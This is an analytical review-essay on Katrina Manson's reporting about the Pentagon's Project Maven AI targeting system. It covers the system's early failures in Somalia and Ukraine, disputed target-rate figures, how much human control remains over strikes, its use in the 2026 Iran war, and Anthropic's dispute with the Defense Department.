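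In *Rules of engagement*, Cullen (2026) disagrees with Manson about who is responsible when a strike kills civilians. As Cullen reads her, Manson argues that blaming the policy on acceptable targets and casualties shifts responsibility away from those who design and use the AI. Cullen replies that the policy cannot be separated from the AI's design and use, because designers and users choose the settings that put it into effect. Their positions may be closer than Cullen suggests, since both want designers and users to answer for what they do, and Cullen's point is a good reason to reject the excuse Manson objects to.

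Cullen also notes that Manson says little about "meaningful human control", a standard whose key elements the campaign group Article 36 set out in 2016. It would require accurate information, a real chance for a person to intervene, and accountability afterwards. The omission matters because the book is about soldiers approving targets on a screen, and the standard is meant to define when such approval is more than a formality. Cullen still called the book detailed and insightful, and said it was neither the thriller nor the warning described in some of its back-cover endorsements.

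### The Financial Times prize

On 6 October 2026 the FT and the bank Standard Chartered shortlisted *Project Maven* and five other books for their Business Book of the Year award (Roush, 2026, *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year*). The FT is Manson's former employer, and its editor, Roula Khalaf, chairs the judges. Lionel Barber, a former editor of the paper, had endorsed the book, and two FT writers had put it on their lists of the year's best. However, ten judges chose the shortlist, and reviewers with no obvious tie to the FT had been just as enthusiastic.

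Sebastian Mallaby won the award on 2 December for *The Infinity Machine*, about Demis Hassabis and the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*. Manson and the other four runners-up each received £10,000. DeepMind also appears briefly in her story, as the Google team Cukor had first wanted for Project Maven but could not get a reply from.

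## What she reports and argues about AI in war

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved Project Maven in 2017, told Manson that he always saw AI as a stepping stone to autonomy. He used "autonomy at rest" to mean a digital system that finds targets and matches them with weapons, which is roughly what the Maven Smart System became, and "autonomy on the move" to mean drones and other machines that would cross the front line ahead of any soldier. His account supports her finding that the project's backers wanted targeting from the start, despite the public denials, and he had nothing obvious to gain by contradicting the official line.

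Google said in 2018 that its algorithms flagged images for people to review and served only non-offensive purposes. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson recalled asking one of her sources whether the plan had included offensive strikes. He replied that of course it had, and "it's not like we're doing it for kicks". She added that many of the people involved wanted to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians.

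### Somalia, Google and Palantir

The early software was poor. One supplier, Clarifai, was a New York start-up whose models had been trained to recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils. Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the first algorithms to analyse drone footage mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. The aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft found finer categories so hard that it settled for two, people and vehicles. Manson pointed out in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that the label "person" alone doesn't help a soldier distinguish civilians from fighters, which the laws of war require.

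The team first tried its algorithms in the field in Somalia, at the end of 2017. It chose the country partly because a failure there would upset few people, and partly because someone on the project knew a commander. The software judged each frame of video separately and might find an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so the markers on the screen flickered. It also marked far too much. The operators found this distracting and, according to Kraus, disconnected the software.

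The project then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark an object with a hollow box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. Eventually, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the screeners had seen. Even the person promoting the software had doubted that it would ever work. More than half of its detections were still wrong, so it was useful mainly for suggesting other places for screeners to look.

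Cukor had wanted Google to build the display as well, as a kind of Google Earth for war. But after the 2018 protests, in which more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, the company decided not to renew its contract. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A start-up called Xnor.ai then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought the start-up and stopped the work.

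Cukor turned to Palantir, whose software he already knew from Afghanistan. Aki Jain, a senior figure at the company, told Manson that Palantir had a bias against AI until Cukor persuaded him to reconsider. The company was also reluctant to design a user interface because it saw itself as a data-analysis firm. It still built a pilot over six months, in competition with others, and this became the Maven Smart System.

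Manson told Hendrix that Cukor probably always expected Palantir to win. That falls short of the favouritism some people alleged, which he denies, but it doesn't suggest a very open contest. Some of her sources said Palantir had been on its way out of the Pentagon, but by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS. As late as 2023, a senior commander gave the Maven system a C-plus, Manson said in her radio interview with Tonya Mosley, which WHRO (2026) also published.

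### The test in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US used Maven to help the Ukrainians find Russian equipment, and at first it failed. Algorithms trained on deserts missed tanks in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they could not assess the damage from a strike. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Accuracy had fallen in much the same way against the green landscape of the Philippines. The network was a separate problem. Data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times, which often delayed it by eight seconds, and some of it never arrived.

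The US collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. The companies retrained their algorithms on them, and scores began to recover. By May the 18th Airborne Corps was often passing the Ukrainians "points of interest", each with an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans chose the term carefully because, in their usage, a point of interest became a target only when someone decided to attack it. They left that decision to Ukraine so that Russia would not treat the US as a direct participant in the war.

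On some days the corps passed on 70 points of interest, and 267 on its busiest day. In one case, sources told Manson, the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it. But locations could be off by up to 50 metres, according to Ethics Unwrapped. Ukraine is her best evidence that Maven helped in a real war, but it also gives good reason to doubt that the system would work well in the first days of a war in a new place, before anyone has had time to retrain it.

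### What the target figures measure

The book's most quoted figures come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In the published extract, the official claims that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that large language models raised it to 5,000. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency, told Manson that the language models, which don't find the objects themselves, can absorb thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts work out possible courses of action.

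Other accounts describe the same figures differently. CSIS describes a fivefold gain in targeting speed, while GZERO Media (2026) refers to the number of targets the system can process. Neither measures strikes, which also require a weapon within range and permission to fire. In the war with Iran, the US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April, after 38 days, the White House had counted more than 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is an average of about 340 a day, far below 5,000.

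The starting figure of under 100 is puzzling too. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the opening attack on Iran was nearly twice the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. If so, the US could hit hundreds of targets in a day long before it had Maven. The official may have meant only targets that analysts find and approve at short notice, not those that planners prepare months ahead. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about a thousand targets for the 2003 war, and that one person planned twice as many for Iran in two weeks. Sankar has a product to sell, but his comparison is clearly about planning.

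Even if the official's figures are exact, they measure only pace. They don't include an error rate or measure whether the strikes achieved their purpose. If one target in 50 were a mistake, 100 targets a day would include two mistakes, and 5,000 would include 100, even though the software was no less accurate. Manson cautioned on Democracy Now! that the thousand strikes on the first day in Iran were "not exclusively down to AI".

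### Who makes the decision

Manson's account of human control draws on time she spent in 2023 and 2024 with the people developing the Maven Smart System. The 18th Airborne Corps had people at six points in its decision cycle. They assessed the approach to an operation, assessed the data, decided to act, communicated the decision, fired, and communicated the result. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and a person only supervised at a fourth, where the system collected data. According to the Verge interview, only the decision to act and the action itself remained fully human.

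So a person still decided whether to fire, but relied largely on what the software had found and assessed. An artillery officer told Manson he accepted the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He had begun as a sceptic and had little idea why the machine had flagged each target, according to GZERO Media.

Manson points out that officials promise a human in the loop, but Pentagon policy doesn't require one. The policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She calls this vague and thinks it implies supervision. The wording could cover both an officer who approves every shot and one who launches a drone and watches what it does.

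Captain Timothy Hawkins, Central Command's spokesman, told Manson that AI tools do not make targeting decisions and that commanders choose targets through a rigorous legal process. Her six points are consistent with his statement, but they raise the question of how much the final decision is worth when a person has had seconds to make it and has not seen the evidence behind it. She says that answering this question would require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many separate sources it uses to check a target.

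The Pentagon's internal oversight does not inspire much confidence either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

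### The case for AI and her doubts

Some of the evidence for military AI in Manson's reporting is persuasive. US forces once called off a strike because a farmer was crossing the field. Human analysts took about 40 seconds to notice him, while an algorithm spotted him very quickly. A member of the Maven team who had seen American troops fire on their own side in 2011 told her that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. He also said the machine "can't be worse than a human", but Manson's accuracy figures show that this is wrong.

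A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people always say AI will save lives but don't say how. The farmer's case is a fair answer to her. Kraus raises the harder question of whether commanders who can find targets more efficiently will order more strikes. If they do, AI could reduce civilian deaths per strike and still increase the total.

Supporters also expect AI to deter China from attacking Taiwan. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, wants enough autonomous craft in the air and sea around the island to hold off an invasion for a month. Supporters argue that the Maven Smart System makes decisions easier to trace because it tags every piece of data. Manson accepts that this could improve accountability, depending on how the military uses it, but she mainly credits better data systems rather than AI.

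Manson argues in several interviews that AI is only as good as the question someone asks it and the data behind the answer. One of her examples is the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The embassy had moved, and the US relied on an out-of-date map. Someone became worried and tried to telephone, but could not reach the right person in time. She says a connected system might have raised the alarm sooner, or might have sent the wrong target through even faster.

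She also thinks the military must understand how a system fails before soldiers depend on it. In Afghanistan in 2001, US troops were using a device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, the coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. She differs here from Cukor, who wanted to improve software by sending it to war early. The algorithms did improve in Somalia and Ukraine, which supports him, but his method puts people in danger when faults appear.

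Her point that hitting targets is not a strategy also applies to intelligence. A commander with a long list of targets may still misjudge the will to fight, as she says the US did in Afghanistan before it withdrew. She also asks whether fighting at a distance, which may spare soldiers some of the trauma of war, makes leaders more willing to start wars.

Her last worry is that surveillance tools used abroad will be used in the US, an idea she calls the "imperial boomerang". In Ukraine, the Maven Smart System took in social media posts, which the US used to judge whether local people were losing the will to resist Russia. She wonders which datasets American domestic agencies now combine in a similar way, and notes that immigration officers already use AI tools. She does not claim that Maven itself is used to watch Americans, and so far she has raised a question more than reported a finding.

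### The war in Iran

The US and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, published within a week, Manson (2026) reported Hawkins's on-the-record confirmation that Central Command was using AI to screen incoming data and generate points of interest. He would not name the tools. People familiar with the operations told her anonymously that these included the Maven Smart System and Claude, and that Claude was working well and had become central to the campaign. The Washington Post had already reported the use of both. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the whole system, since it is one part of Maven.

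On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 175, most of them children. Manson wrote in early March that it was unclear who was responsible and that there was no indication whether AI had played a role. According to the Arms Control Association, the New York Times later reported, citing US officials, that an investigation had found the US responsible.

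The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base. The historian Kevin Baker, quoted in The Verge, blamed people who had failed to update a database and others who had built a system fast enough "to make that failure lethal". His explanation is very close to Manson's account of Belgrade, and it seems more plausible than the early theory that Claude had invented a target. But the reported finding is about whose missile it was, not what Maven contributed.

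The Pentagon increased its commitment to Maven during the war. On 9 March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget. Manson reported that this would happen by the end of September.

### Autonomous weapons and the Anthropic dispute

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Manson names two American projects to build such weapons, both with a possible war over Taiwan in mind: Goalkeeper, an aerial drone that can take off from the side of a ship, and Whiplash, a programme for armed jet skis. The Pentagon wants them because China would probably jam the signals used to steer drones remotely.

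Manson is not quite consistent about how advanced these weapons are. She writes in the book that such systems could kill entirely on their own, but said on the podcast with Bateman that Goalkeeper and Whiplash "aren't quite there". The details she gives support the second account. Maven's algorithms learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer, but spray on a boat's only lens could make them lose track of a ship. In one test, an autonomous boat switched itself on while another boat was towing it, tipped that boat's captain into the water and turned towards him. The CIA smuggled early versions of the jet skis into Ukraine, and one later washed up in Turkey.

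Officials told her they would accept more risk at sea, where a weapon that misses would hit water, than in a city. Their reasoning assumes that civilian ships have had time to leave. Manson doubts that anyone can control these weapons well enough to arm them with confidence.

Autonomous weapons were also central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to give the military permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Manson says the negotiations depended partly on the word "appropriate" in the Pentagon's policy. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and moved to bar military contractors from doing business with it.

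Three days later Bloomberg revealed that Anthropic had bid to take part in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands. ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026) carries the full report. According to an unnamed person familiar with the bid, Claude would have turned a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinated the drones, but would not have chosen targets or decided when to fire. A human could have monitored and stopped the swarm, so Anthropic did not think the work crossed its red line.

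This distinction is real but small. The contest's later stages ran from "launch to termination", and a defence official had said the work would affect how lethal the drones were. The Pentagon did not select Anthropic, for reasons Bloomberg could not establish. It chose a bid from SpaceX and xAI, and two from defence companies that named OpenAI as a partner. Google also advanced but dropped out after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

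Manson finds it hard to tell how much of the dispute is about principle and how much is about politics, since President Trump has attacked Anthropic as a left-wing company. She points out that Anthropic was early to put its models on classified networks, where no supplier can see everything the military does with them. She also doubts that its refusal will slow the development of autonomous weapons while its rivals are willing to help.

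In June she told The Wire China that US forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models "months ago", along with about 90% of classified work overall. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. But Manson's sources had praised Claude in March, and Michael was in a lawsuit with its maker, Anthropic, which was challenging the supply-chain designation. He expected a ruling from the federal appeals court in Washington within a month or two.
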